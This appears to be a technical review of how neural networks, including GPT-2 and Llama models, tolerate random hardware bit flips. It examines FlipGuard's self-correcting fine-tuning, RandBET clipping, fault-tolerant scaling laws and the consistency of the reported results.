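Each batch gets a new set of random bit flips. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the flips start only after the loss falls below 1.75. Random guessing gives a loss of about 2.30, so the network has already learned something by then. When the flips were present from the start, the network sometimes failed to learn at all.

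The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that a network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights misclassified. The rows with separate limits for each layer come from a follow-up by Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*.

| Training | No bit errors | 0.5% of bits wrong | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither clipping nor flips | 4.32 | 11.28 | 32.05 | 68.65 |
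| Clipping at 0.1 | 4.82 | 6.95 | 8.93 | 12.22 |
| Clipping at 0.1, flips at 1% | 4.90 | 6.36 | 7.41 | 8.65 |
| Clipping per layer | 4.96 | 6.21 | 7.04 | 8.14 |
| Clipping per layer, flips at 0.1% | 4.49 | 5.80 | 6.65 | 7.59 |
| Clipping per layer, flips at 1% | 4.62 | 5.62 | 6.36 | 7.02 |

These percentages are per-bit error rates. A rate of 1% means about 440,000 wrong bits, which affect 7.7% of the weights. FlipGuard gives its fault rates as the share of parameters hit, so a 1% bit error rate falls between its 5% and 10% settings.

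Clipping accounts for most of the improvement. At a 1% bit error rate, it cuts the misclassification rate from 32.05% to 8.93%, and training on injected bit flips lowers it by only another 1.5 points. This training helps more at higher bit error rates and with 4-bit weights.

The 2021 paper estimates that low-voltage operation cuts energy use by about 20% with 8-bit weights, with an accuracy loss of less than 0.8 percentage points, and by about 30% with 4-bit weights, with a loss of less than 2 points. These estimates are based on measurements of SRAM accesses, so the saving for a whole chip would be smaller.

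The method of converting weights to integers strongly affected how well the networks tolerated bit errors. At a bit error rate of 0.05%, a network with one scale factor for all its weights misclassified 86.01% of images, compared with 5.51% when each layer had its own factor. With a single factor, a few large weights in one layer set the scale for the whole network, and therefore the size of the errors. In a 4-bit network with clipping, rounding to the nearest integer instead of always rounding down reduced misclassification at the same bit error rate from 90.40% to 5.75%, although it improved clean accuracy by only half a point.

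### Why clipping makes a network redundant

Shrinking every weight to a tenth of its size also shrinks the integer scale, so a flip is just as large relative to the weights as before. Smaller absolute errors therefore don't explain the result. Stutz and colleagues attribute the benefit to a conflict between clipping and the training objective. The usual classification loss favors confident predictions, which require large differences between the scores (logits) for the different classes. A network with a tight weight limit can produce large logits only by using many weights together.

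Suppose an output has to reach 10 and all its inputs are 1. With weights of up to 1, ten connections are enough. If the highest bit of one weight flips, the weight changes by about 1, which is 10% of the output. If weights are limited to 0.1, the network needs a hundred connections, and flipping the highest bit of one weight changes it by about 0.1, or 1% of the output.

Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation with label smoothing, which reduces the pressure on the network to be confident by setting the target probability of the correct class to 0.9 instead of 1. With clipping at 0.15 and 1% of bits wrong, label smoothing raised the error rate from 13.08% to 29.40%, as the explanation predicts. With clipping at 0.05, the error rate barely changed, from 7.18% to 7.30%, presumably because a network with such small weights needs many of them even to reach 0.9. A limit of 0.025 was too tight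 for the network to become confident, and its clean error rose to 7.10%.

FlipGuard probably gains little of this benefit, because its clipping limit is just below 2 and nearly all of GPT-2's parameters are already far smaller. This loose limit makes the exponent mask safe but does not force the model to spread its computation over more weights.

RandBET's good results are mostly for faults in weights. The 2021 paper by Stutz and colleagues also flipped bits in input images and activations, which were harder to tolerate. A network trained for faults in all three had a clean error of 9.16%, about twice that of a network trained only for faults in weights. Very tight clipping increased the error from activation faults. With 0.5% of activation bits flipped, the error was 27.36% with a per-layer limit of 0.1 and 21.58% with a limit of 0.25. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of images, training on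 flips also had a smaller advantage over clipping alone.

### Random flips or a map of bad cells

The faulty cells of a low-voltage chip stay the same from one moment to the next, so one could measure them and train the network for that pattern. Stutz and colleagues found that this works only for the pattern used in training. A network trained on a fixed pattern with 2.5% of bits wrong misclassified 7.87% of images under that pattern. When the voltage was higher and only 1% of bits were wrong, the error rose to 14.14%, even though the network had encountered all of those wrong bits in training. It had evidently come to depend on the other errors too. A second network, with clipping, misclassified 61.59% of images when the 2.5% of wrong bits were in random places.

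Networks trained on random flips did much better on real error patterns. On one chip, 1.08% of bits were wrong, with the errors concentrated in certain columns and more often from 0 to 1 than the reverse. The network with per-layer clipping misclassified 7.34% of images on this chip, although it was trained on evenly distributed flips. This is useful for language models too, since fine-tuning a separate model for every GPU would be impractical.

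### FlipGuard's self-correcting fine-tuning

FlipGuard starts from a model that someone else has already trained. If θ stands for all its parameters, each round of the algorithm by Chen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Choose a fixed share of the parameters at random, for example 1%, and flip one random bit in each. This produces a corrupted copy, θ̃.
2. Compute the task loss, which measures how far the answers are from the correct ones, and the self-correction loss, which measures how much the flips change the output.
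3. Update the original parameters θ to reduce the weighted sum of both losses.
4. Apply the exponent mask and clip the parameters.

The self-correction loss is

L_SC = the average over inputs x of ‖f(x; θ̃) − f(x; θ)‖₂,

where f(x; θ) is the model's output. The double bars denote the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. This loss doesn't need correct answers, because it compares the model only with itself.

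It also can't stand alone, since a model that gives the same output for every input has a self-correction loss of zero. The task loss prevents this, but the paper gives two versions of it. In the equation, the total is

L_task(θ) + λ × L_SC,

where λ sets the weight of the self-correction loss. In the algorithm, the task loss uses the corrupted parameters instead:

L_task(θ̃) + λ × L_SC.

In the first version, the correct answers train only the clean model, and the corrupted model learns to imitate it. If the clean model calls a positive film review negative, the corrupted model learns the same mistake until the task loss corrects the clean model. This version protects clean accuracy directly. In the second version, the correct answers train the corrupted model, and the clean model learns from them only indirectly, because both models are trained to give similar outputs. This is closer to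 what a model needs on very faulty hardware, but clean accuracy could suffer. The first version is the safer choice for an operator whose hardware rarely fails.

RandBET trains the network on the correct answers with both clean and corrupted weights. Stutz and colleagues report that this prevents a rise in error with clean weights and makes training more stable than using corrupted weights alone.

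If the outputs are logits, measuring the difference with an L2 norm can penalize changes that don't affect the model's probabilities. Suppose the clean model gives logits of 2 and 0 for the two possible answers, while the corrupted one gives 5 and 3. Both assign the same probabilities, because only the difference between the logits counts, yet the L2 distance between their outputs is about 4.2. The model can also reduce the loss by making all its logits smaller, which makes its answers less confident. In RandBET, by contrast, clipping was effective because training pushed the logits to be large. Chen and colleagues observe that too large a λ lowers performance, though they attribute this to the model overfitting to errors.

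The printed algorithm also chooses the flips once per epoch, a complete pass through the training data, and the experiments ran for five epochs. If the algorithm was followed literally, the model was trained on only five or six sets of flips. RandBET draws new flips for every batch, and its experiments with fixed patterns show the problems that reusing flips can cause. "Epoch" may be loose wording for a training step, but anyone who implements FlipGuard should draw new flips at every step.

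### What happens when the top exponent bit flips in training

At FlipGuard's 1% setting, the 1.24 million flips in the smallest GPT-2 should include about 38,900 flips of the top exponent bit in FP32. Even the 0.1% setting should include about 3,900. Each of these flips would raise a typical weight to around 10^37, so later calculations could overflow, and training needs finite numbers.

The forward pass may already fail, because products and sums of such large numbers can overflow to infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN. If the loss is NaN, so is the gradient for essentially every parameter, and a single update destroys the model. Clipping in step 4 would not prevent this, because it leaves NaN unchanged. In a milder case, the overflow occurs only inside a normalization layer, which then passes no useful gradient to the layers before it, so the model is not destroyed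 but learns almost nothing.

Chen and colleagues do not explain how they avoid this. Limiting the size of the gradient, a common safeguard, does not help once the gradient contains NaN. Skipping every step with an infinite or NaN loss would skip nearly all of them. The simplest solution would be to apply the exponent mask to the corrupted copy before computing the losses. This would match a deployed model whose weights pass through the mask on every read, but the printed algorithm applies the mask only after the update.

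The injected faults may also have been milder than flips chosen uniformly among 32 bits, as the tests with a fixed number of flips suggested. That would explain how fine-tuning could work without the mask.

Computing the gradient is a second difficulty, because a bit flip is not a smooth function. Stutz and colleagues compute the gradient at the corrupted weights and apply it to the clean ones, as if the flip had added a constant. This is correct for a mantissa bit. But if the sign bit flips, the corrupted weight is −w, so the true gradient has the opposite sign to the one applied. If the top exponent bit flips from 0 to 1 in FP32, the true gradient is 2^128 times as large as the one applied. These errors affect only the weights with flips, which limits the harm. At the 1% setting, the other 99% receive the correct gradient for a network with some corrupted weights, so training can adjust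 them to compensate.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use this separation of the two directions as a training method in *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*. They simulate hardware noise in detail when computing the output and ignore it when passing the gradient back through that step. They work on analog chips, which calculate with physical quantities such as electric charge and so produce slightly inexact results. Compared with standard training on noise, their method made training 2.2 times as fast, reduced peak memory use by 37.9% and lowered perplexity on a text task by 0.72. It would not solve the problem of the top exponent bit, because a gradient passed back through a layer is multiplied by that layer's weights, and a weight of 10^37 would make it overflow.

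RandBET avoids this difficulty because an integer weight stays within its range whichever bit flips. Even so, in a variant that trains on the most harmful flips it can find, the loss was sometimes ten to a hundred times the clean loss, and Stutz and colleagues had to limit each gradient entry to between −0.05 and 0.05.

### Do faults during fine-tuning justify injecting them?

Chen and colleagues motivate self-correcting fine-tuning by comparing faults that occur at different times. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on SST-2 film reviews, where its accuracy without faults is 92.73%.

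| Share of values hit | Faults in gradients during fine-tuning | Faults in all values during fine-tuning | Faults in all values during inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 77.34% | 75.12% | 81.31% |
| 1% | 71.88% | 69.89% | 75.61% |

Faults during fine-tuning did more damage, probably because a corrupted gradient changes the parameters and the next steps build on the result. Gradients seem to be the main route for this damage, since faults in gradients alone caused most of the loss shown in the table.

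The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the paper does not report how often faults were injected or whether the fine-tuned models were also exposed to faults during the final test. With about 67,000 training sentences and a batch size of 16, five epochs take roughly 21,000 steps. If new faults are injected at every step, the fine-tuned model is exposed to thousands of times as many faults as the model exposed only at inference.

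Taken alone, the comparison suggests that injecting faults harms a model rather than protecting it at inference, because the models exposed to random flips during fine-tuning came out worse. In that case, the wrong gradients and parameters became part of the model. Self-correcting fine-tuning instead flips bits in a temporary copy, measures the effect, and updates the clean parameters with a correctly computed gradient. Evidence that this protects a model has to come from models fine-tuned with and without injected flips and then tested under the same faults. The FlipGuard paper includes such a test in its ablation study, which removes parts of the defence one at a time.

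Self-correcting fine-tuning also offers no protection against real faults while it is running. It assumes reliable hardware for training and unreliable hardware for use.

### Language models trained from scratch on faults

Chen and colleagues suggest that injecting faults during pretraining might make models more resilient, but they lacked the computing power to try it. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) tried it in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*. They used about 40,000 GPU-hours to train thousands of language models on web text, in sixteen sizes from 7.9 million to 930 million parameters.

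The software injected these faults by dropping products from matrix multiplications rather than flipping bits. It divided each sum of products into blocks of four and dropped each block with probability p, as if one factor in each product had been zero. It selected new blocks to drop for every piece of text and every pass, with p set to one of seventeen values from 0 to 0.2.

McCourt and colleagues measured the damage by comparing each faulty model with a smaller fault-free model that predicts text equally well. If a model with N parameters, trained and tested with faults, matches a fault-free model with η parameters, its effective capacity is η. For example, a faulty model with 100 million parameters that matches a fault-free model with 60 million has an η/N of 0.6, which means the faults reduce its effective capacity by 40%.

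How this fraction changes with network size matters more than its value for any one model. A simple way to tolerate errors is to have the network do the same work several times. A larger network has more places where something can go wrong, so it must repeat the work more times, and the useful fraction shrinks towards zero. Better error-correcting codes keep the useful fraction constant at any size by spreading information over many elements.

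In the experiments, η/N fell as the models grew, then began to rise again. Repetition would not produce this rise, so McCourt and colleagues take it as a sign that the models learn something like an efficient code. They have not looked for this code inside the networks.

### The extra term in the scaling law

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size N and the number of training tokens D. The study uses the form

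L = E + L_N + L_D,

where E is the loss that no model can get below, L_N is the part that shrinks with size, and L_D is the part that shrinks with more data. For the size term, McCourt and colleagues write

ln L_N = α₀ − α₁n − α₂n², with n = ln(N / 40 million).

Standard scaling laws have no α₂, so each doubling of model size reduces L_N by the same percentage. With faults, α₁ was smaller, which means models near 40 million parameters gained less from an increase in size. But α₂ was positive, so the benefit of each doubling increased with size. Without α₂, the formula fitted the faulty models badly.

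Setting the loss of a faulty model equal to that of a fault-free one, with unlimited data and the same E, gives

ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²,

where c₁ = 1 − α₁(p)/α₁(0), c₂ = α₂(p)/α₁(0), and c₀ depends on the α₀ values. This is a parabola that opens upwards, with its lowest point at n = c₁/(2c₂). At that size, the faulty model gains exactly as much from growing as the fault-free one, and beyond it the faulty model catches up.

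In a made-up example, α₁ is 0.30 without faults and 0.27 with them, and α₂ is 0.01. Then c₁ is 0.1, c₂ is 0.033, and the lowest point is at n = 1.5, or about 180 million parameters.

The same formula shows why we cannot extend the curve. A parabola rises without limit, so a large enough faulty model would outperform a fault-free model of the same size, which is hardly plausible with unlimited data. If faults also raise E, the gap never closes however large the model becomes, and the faulty model's useful fraction falls towards zero. Otherwise, the fraction can level off near 1.

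The experiments cannot distinguish these cases. Even for the largest models, L_N was at least half as large as E, too far from the floor to measure it. McCourt and colleagues therefore set E to 1.55 for every fault rate, which assumes that faults do not raise it. They conjecture that below some threshold fault rate, the useful fraction stays above a fixed positive value at any model size. They estimate that a test with about 100 billion parameters would take around 100 million GPU-hours.

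The recovery is better supported than the conjecture, because it also appears in the measured losses once the effect of limited data is subtracted. But that correction matters most for the largest models, which were trained on at most 20 tokens per parameter, while the smaller ones were trained on up to 320.

The fall in η/N at small sizes may partly come from the experiment's design, which injected no faults into the embedding table or the output head. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and the proportions given in the paper, these hold nearly half of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 2% in the largest. Larger models therefore have a much larger share of their parameters exposed to faults, which would lower η/N even if they tolerated faults equally well. It would also make the later recovery more impressive.

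### Fault tolerance takes more training data

Faults also make training less efficient. Let δ be the number of tokens at which a fault-free model reaches the same data term L_D as a faulty model trained on D tokens. The ratio between them is given by

ln(D/δ) = [β₀(p) − β₀(0)]/β₁(0) + [1 − β₁(p)/β₁(0)] × ln(D / 40 million),

where β₀ and β₁ describe how L_D falls with more data. Since β₁ was smaller at higher fault rates, the ratio grows with the amount of training. If faults reduced β₁ by 10%, for instance, a hundred times as much data would raise the ratio by a factor of 100^0.1, or about 1.6. The relative cost of fault tolerance would therefore be highest for models with very long training runs, and commercial language models belong to this group.

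FlipGuard fine-tunes an existing model, so it doesn't have to repeat the original training. It is an open question whether a short fine-tuning run can produce the same kind of fault tolerance as training on faults from the start, since fine-tuning only adjusts existing weights, while faults present throughout training can shape how the model's internal structure develops.

### When training and deployment do not match

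McCourt and colleagues also tested models at fault rates different from those used in training. The models had 50 million parameters and were trained on eight amounts of data, with eight random starts for each.

Models trained without faults deteriorated as soon as faults appeared, and those trained on more data deteriorated more. Extra training data helped less than usual at low fault rates and made the models worse at higher ones. A likely cause is that ordinary models rely on a few unusually large weights and activations, and little else in the network can replace one if a fault removes it. Other researchers have found that the number of these large values grows during training.

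Part of the damage was a rise in temperature, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A model could correct this by rescaling its logits. To find the part that rescaling can't repair, the study compares the probabilities P without faults and Q with faults. Let P* be the version of P, rescaled to some temperature, that comes closest to Q. The difference then splits exactly into two parts,

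D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P*) + D(P*‖P),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The second part is the change in temperature, and the first is scrambling, a change in which tokens the model prefers. In models trained without faults, scrambling also grew quickly. Adjusting the temperature would therefore have repaired only some of the damage.

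Models trained with injected faults kept almost all their capacity at fault rates up to the one used in training. At higher rates, their temperature rose and they began to lose capacity.

RandBET's networks degraded less sharply when the fault rate exceeded the one used in training. With per-layer clipping and training at a bit error rate of 0.1%, the networks' error was 7.59% when 1.5% of the bits were wrong, fifteen times the rate in training. Training at 1% gave 7.02%, and clipping alone gave 8.14%. Clipping provides most of the protection in these networks, whereas McCourt and colleagues' models were protected only by their training, so a wrong guess about the fault rate raises the error of RandBET's networks only slightly.

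It is therefore safer to train at a higher flip rate than expected in use. Chen and colleagues by default used the same set of flip rates for fine-tuning and inference, so their main results provide little evidence about what happens when the two differ. Real memory will usually have far fewer flips than even their lowest setting. RandBET models and those of McCourt and colleagues worked at flip rates below their training rates, which suggests that FlipGuard models would too. However, training for so many flips may reduce clean accuracy in exchange for protection that the operator will rarely need.

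Analog chips pose the same problem in another form because their noise changes over time. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) examines how closely the noise used in training must match the hardware's noise, and what to do if an exact match is impossible. *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (2026) notes that most methods address specific hardware effects with rough noise models, so they reveal little about when training can compensate at all.

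### From dropped products to flipped bits

McCourt and colleagues' results apply to a kind of chip that would run at a voltage too low for reliable arithmetic. To catch errors, it would carry along with each calculation the remainder after division by a small number. After every four products, the chip would compare the remainder with the running sum. If they disagreed, it would discard the last four products and continue from the previous sum, so the wrong value would never enter the model's later calculations, however large it was. In an example with 12-bit numbers, a 3-bit remainder adds only a few percent to the circuit.

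An ordinary GPU has no such check in its arithmetic, so a weight that jumps to 10^37 enters the sum. Training on dropped products does not prepare a model for weights that large, so the exponent mask would still be necessary.

Even with the mask, flipped bits differ from missing values. In the earlier example of the FP32 weight 0.05, the mask leaves 31 bits exposed. Flipping any one of four exponent bits shrinks the weight almost to zero, which is much like dropping a product. Flipping another exponent bit raises the weight to 0.8, a change of 0.75 instead of about 0.05. The squared error from that flip is 56 times as large as the squared errors of the four shrinking flips added together. Training a model to manage without some of its weights therefore may not prepare it for a weight that is sixteen times too large.

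The experiments also removed a new set of blocks for each piece of text, whereas a flipped weight stays wrong. This difference is probably the smaller problem, because models that had to work with any random set of missing blocks should also tolerate one set that persists. The experiments also left normalization and the other supporting operations free from faults. These operations make up less than 1% of the arithmetic in large models, but a flip in a normalization parameter affects every token.

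Setting weights with flipped bits to zero could bring the two closer. Weight Nulling, one of the schemes that Ko and colleagues tested, does this with one parity bit per weight. At a per-bit error rate of 10^−4, about 0.16% of 16-bit weights would contain a flip and become zero, a tiny fraction of what McCourt and colleagues' models learned to tolerate.

However, parity misses two flips in the same weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights would have about 1,200 such double flips, and about 150 of them would include the top exponent bit. In those cases, the exponent mask could run first and repair that bit, and the parity check would then detect the other flip. This combination seems promising in theory, but none of these studies tests it.

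### Larger language models

FlipGuard's largest test model has 3 billion parameters, and McCourt and colleagues' largest has fewer than 1 billion. Fine-tuning on random bit flips therefore remains unproven for models above 7 billion parameters, which many operators would want to protect.

Memory is one obstacle. In FP32, 3 billion parameters take 12 GB and their gradients another 12 GB, but the two RTX 2080 Ti cards that Chen and colleagues used have a total of only 22 GB. They must have stored the numbers in a smaller format, moved some of them off the GPUs, or trained only part of the model. They recommend LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. This would make it possible to fine-tune larger models in the same memory, but training could then no longer make the original weights more redundant, and would have to compensate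 for faults entirely through the small matrices.

*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) takes a similar approach for analog chips, adapting existing language models to them without full retraining. McCourt and colleagues also mention earlier models with billions of weights that tolerate some hardware faults, but each project covered only one model size. Analog noise usually shifts many values slightly, whereas a bit flip can change one value enormously, so a model that tolerates analog noise may not tolerate bit flips.

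The available results on bit flips in larger models come from tests of error-correcting codes. With *SANAI*'s check bits, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B stayed the same to two decimal places with 8% of bits flipped, while the perplexity of the two smallest models rose steeply. This pattern resembles McCourt and colleagues' finding that larger models cope better, but in *SANAI* the codes correct the errors and the models were not trained on faults.

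## What FlipGuard gains and what it costs

FlipGuard restores on average a little under half of the accuracy lost when faults hit 1% of a model's parameters. Chen and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, OpenLLaMA-3B, Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.2-1B and BERT, an early model that classifies text instead of generating it. They ran each model on two to four of nine tasks, for a total of 18 combinations. Fine-tuning lasted five epochs on two RTX 2080 Ti cards, consumer GPUs from 2018. They flipped bits in 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the parameters during both fine-tuning and testing, and used the 1% setting for their main comparison.

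### Results with 1% of parameters hit

The table shows selected results. MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. The last column is the gain from FlipGuard divided by the loss without it.

| Model and task | No faults | Faults, no defence | Faults, FlipGuard | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 93.18% | 76.12% | 85.39% | 54% |
| BERT, MRPC | 87.64% | 70.27% | 75.93% | 33% |
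| GPT-2, SST-2 | 92.73% | 75.61% | 80.58% | 29% |
| GPT-2, MMLU | 45.17% | 32.71% | 38.94% | 50% |
| Gemma 2, MRPC | 88.68% | 69.38% | 73.88% | 23% |
| Llama 3.2, GSM8K | 44.41% | 32.35% | 38.84% | 54% |
| GPT-2, Wikitext-103 (perplexity) | 40.45 | 92.64 | 56.29 | 70% |
| OpenLLaMA, Wikitext-103 (perplexity) | 22.89 | 55.94 | 40.62 | 46% |

The paper's two headline figures are a gain of 9.27 points for BERT on SST-2 and a drop of 36.35 in GPT-2's perplexity. The abstract presents both as averages, but each matches a single row of the results.

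FlipGuard recovers less than half of the accuracy lost to faults. On the fifteen tasks with scores in percent, faults lower the average score by about 16 points without a defence and by about 9 with FlipGuard. BERT mislabels 7% of film reviews on healthy hardware, 24% with faults and no defence, and 15% with faults and FlipGuard. On MRPC, a program that always answered "yes" would score almost as well as the unprotected models do with faults, because about two thirds of the sentence pairs do mean the same thing.

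Scores like these can also fail to show damage. Sun and colleagues warn that a model may look resilient by its accuracy while the text it generates gets markedly worse. Perplexity has a similar limitation, since it does not measure the text a model generates.

The paper compares FlipGuard with five other defences, and FlipGuard scores best in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task. NeuroPots, which plants decoy neurons to attract bit flips, scores best in the other three, which are BERT on MRPC and Gemma 2 on MRPC and SST-2. In six of the 15, FlipGuard's lead over the runner-up is smaller than the spread (±) the paper gives for FlipGuard's own score. Its clearest leads are 19 points of perplexity for GPT-2 and about 6 points of accuracy each for BERT on SST-2 and on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

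The choice of rivals also favours FlipGuard slightly. One is ordinary SEC-DED, and the other four come from research on deliberate attacks that target the most sensitive bits. Some of them did worse than no defence. One method based on binarization-aware training lowered BERT's SST-2 score under faults from 76.12% to 70.19%. NeuroPots was the best of the five rivals in 15 of the 18 combinations, which is strange because it relies on decoys to mislead attackers, and decoys can't divert random faults such as those caused by cosmic rays.

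### Which part of the defence does the work

Chen and colleagues tested the two parts of FlipGuard separately on GPT-2 and SST-2. The table gives accuracy, with the gain over no defence in brackets.

| Share of parameters hit | No defence | Self-correcting fine-tuning only | Exponent-bit protection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81.31% | 82.44% (+1.13) | 84.32% (+3.01) | 85.92% (+4.61) |
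| 1% | 75.61% | 77.32% (+1.71) | 78.34% (+2.73) | 80.58% (+4.97) |
| 5% | 66.31% | 72.12% (+5.81) | 74.23% (+7.92) | 76.56% (+10.25) |
| 10% | 60.81% | 70.97% (+10.16) | 71.56% (+10.75) | 74.12% (+13.31) |

Exponent-bit protection helps more than fine-tuning at every fault rate and needs no injected faults during training, so someone who expects few faults can get most of the benefit from it alone. At 0.1% and 1%, the two parts together gain slightly more than the sum of their separate gains. At 10%, the separate gains add up to 20.91 points but the combination gains only 13.31, so the two parts must be fixing many of the same errors. The fine-tuning gain at 1% is about as large as the spread of the scores in the main results (±1.65 without a defence), and the ablation results don't include spreads.

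FlipGuard's gains differ sharply between components. With faults in 1% of one component's parameters, it raised GPT-2's MMLU accuracy by 8.15 points for the embedding layer (to 37.25%) and by 7.13 for attention (to 38.45%). The gain was only 0.70 points for the MLPs and 0.40 for LayerNorm, partly because faults in those components did less harm. But FlipGuard also recovered a smaller share of the lost accuracy in the MLPs, which hold 46% of GPT-2's parameters: about an eighth, compared with about half in embeddings and attention. The paper does not explain this difference, although the exponent mask works the same way on MLP and attention weights.

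### Accuracy on healthy hardware

The most important missing number is the accuracy of a FlipGuard-protected model without faults, which neither the text nor the tables give. The "no faults" column in the main results describes the unprotected model. Chen and colleagues do plot robustness and task accuracy against λ, the weight of the self-correction loss, and setting λ too high lowers performance.

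In the ablation, the protected GPT-2 scored 85.92% on SST-2 with bit flips in 0.1% of its parameters, and it should do at least as well with none. Its clean accuracy is therefore probably between 85.92% and the original 92.73%, a range too wide to be of much use.

A small loss would already matter. Suppose FlipGuard costs c points on healthy hardware and gains 4.97 points when 1% of the parameters are hit. If the hardware is in the faulty state for a fraction f of the time, the defence pays off only if

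f × 4.97 > (1 − f) × c.

With c = 0.5, f has to exceed 9%, which means the smallest GPT-2 would have to run with 1.24 million flipped bits for about a tenth of its working life. A loss of half a point is plausible, since image classifiers lost 0.2 to 0.6 points with the clipping and fault training that Stutz and colleagues used.

### LoRA and the 22% overhead

Self-correcting fine-tuning takes longer than ordinary fine-tuning because it needs two outputs for every batch, one from the clean parameters and one from the corrupted ones. To reduce the cost, Chen and colleagues recommend LoRA, which adds the product of two small trainable matrices, A and B, to each fixed weight matrix W:

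W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A,

where A has r rows, B has r columns and α is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With r = 32, A and B together contain 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Only these need gradients and the other bookkeeping of training, which saves a great deal of memory. It saves less computing time, because every token still has to pass through W.

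With LoRA, FlipGuard took 22% more computing time than standard fine-tuning for GPT-2 on SST-2. Chen and colleagues explain that LoRA lets them compute the clean and corrupted outputs in a single forward pass. Some extra work remains because the two versions of the model share an input only in the first layer. After that, the GPU has to multiply two different sets of activations by W. It can do both at once with little extra time if it has spare capacity, as it may well have with a small model and batches of 16 short sentences. For a large model that keeps the GPU busy, the overhead could be much closer to 100%.

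The paper also doesn't define "standard fine-tuning". If it means training all the weights, the 22% overhead is what remains after subtracting the time LoRA saves, so the self-correction loss itself adds more than 22%. The paper reports a gain of 4.97 points for this LoRA version, the same figure as in the main results. Either all the main results used LoRA, or the gain and the overhead come from different experiments.

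### Is fine-tuning practical for large models?

*LM-Fix* (2025), which proposes detecting and repairing flips without retraining, describes fine-tuning defences as computationally infeasible for models with billions of parameters because of their high latency and storage demands. FlipGuard's experiments are weak evidence against this, since they stop at 3 billion parameters and the 22% figure comes from a much smaller model.

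Two tutorials from AICrossSim, a project that simulates models on unreliable hardware, give a better one. Their method differs from FlipGuard's, but they also fine-tune with LoRA under injected flips. In every linear layer except the output head, each bit of the weights and activations flips with probability 2^−16, or about 1.5 × 10^−5. The software then sets any value above a fixed threshold to zero, which removes the very large values that exponent flips produce.

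In AICrossSim's *Bitflip-Aware LoRA Fine-Tuning*, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.91 to 1,008.95 with bit flips, and fine-tuning brought it down to 11.01. The clipping thresholds, 1.25 for weights and 30 for activations, may have caused much of the rise. When the project tried the same thresholds on a 70-billion-parameter model, they cut off valid values, and perplexity reached about 16,000 before any bits were flipped. If the smaller model also has activations above 30, fine-tuning may mostly have adapted it to the clipping.

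AICrossSim's *Bitflip-Aware LoRA Fine-Tuning with FSDP2 (Llama-3-70B)* is more convincing. The project measured the largest weight (126.5) and the largest activation (3,680), then set the thresholds to 256 and 8,192. Bit flips raised perplexity from 6.17 to 89.28. Fine-tuning lowered the training loss to between 2.5 and 2.7, which corresponds to a perplexity of 12 to 15.

The fine-tuning run used four NVIDIA B200 GPUs and stopped after 7,900 steps, or about 518 million tokens. At the reported 1,095 tokens per second, that takes about five and a half days, or a day and a half if the rate is per GPU. Meta trained the original model on roughly 15 trillion tokens, about 29,000 times as many. "Infeasible" is therefore too strong a word, since an organisation that can run a 70-billion-parameter model can afford to fine-tune it this way.

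Whether it should is unclear. With bit flips, the tuned model still had about twice the perplexity that the original had on healthy hardware. AICrossSim, like the FlipGuard paper, gives no score for the tuned model without flips.

FlipGuard's clipping step also poses a problem, because it limits every weight to just below 2 and would shrink a measured weight of 126.5 by a factor of more than 60. Such weights are extremely rare, as 99.99% of the weights in Llama-3-70B are no larger than about 0.125. But a few very large weights can matter a great deal to a language model, and nobody has reported how clipping them affects Llama-3-70B. An operator could leave the layers that contain them unmasked and protect those layers in some other way.

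### Do the figures add up?

Some of FlipGuard's results are hard to reconcile with how floating-point numbers work. With uniformly random flips in FP32, the 1% setting should push about 39,000 of GPT-2's weights to around 10^37. About 26,600 of these would be in the attention and MLP layers, which process every sentence, so accuracy on SST-2 should fall to about 50%, the same as guessing. The paper reports 75.61%. At the 10% setting, with ten times as many such weights, it still reports 60.81%. Newer models can fail after far fewer flips. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), a single random exponent flip in the first five blocks cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%.

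The scores with the exponent mask are easier to believe. In the running example, every weight in a layer is 0.05. If bit flips hit 1% of the weights and the mask repairs every top exponent bit, the remaining flips add a root-mean-square error of about 27% of the weights' size, nearly all from the few weights that jump to 0.8. The figure would differ in a real layer, where the weights vary in size, but should have the same order of magnitude. An error that large could well lower GPT-2's accuracy to 78.34% without making the model guess at random.

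If so, the implausible number is the unprotected baseline, and the paper may understate how much the mask helps. Against uniformly random flips in FP32, exponent-bit protection should gain about 28 points at the 1% setting, not 2.73. Fine-tuning alone should gain almost nothing, because training can't prepare a model for thousands of weights around 10^37, yet the paper reports gains of 1.71 points at 1% and 10.16 at 10%.

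The simplest explanation is that the injected faults were milder than uniformly random ones, which would also fit the tests with a fixed number of flips. The limited damage would be less surprising if most of the faults hit the mantissa. *GoldenTransformer* (2025) injected single mantissa flips into ten layers of the smallest GPT-2, one layer at a time, and found a significant rise in perplexity for only one layer. However, Chen and colleagues also tested individual bit positions and found that flipping the top exponent bit did the most damage, so their software can evidently flip it.

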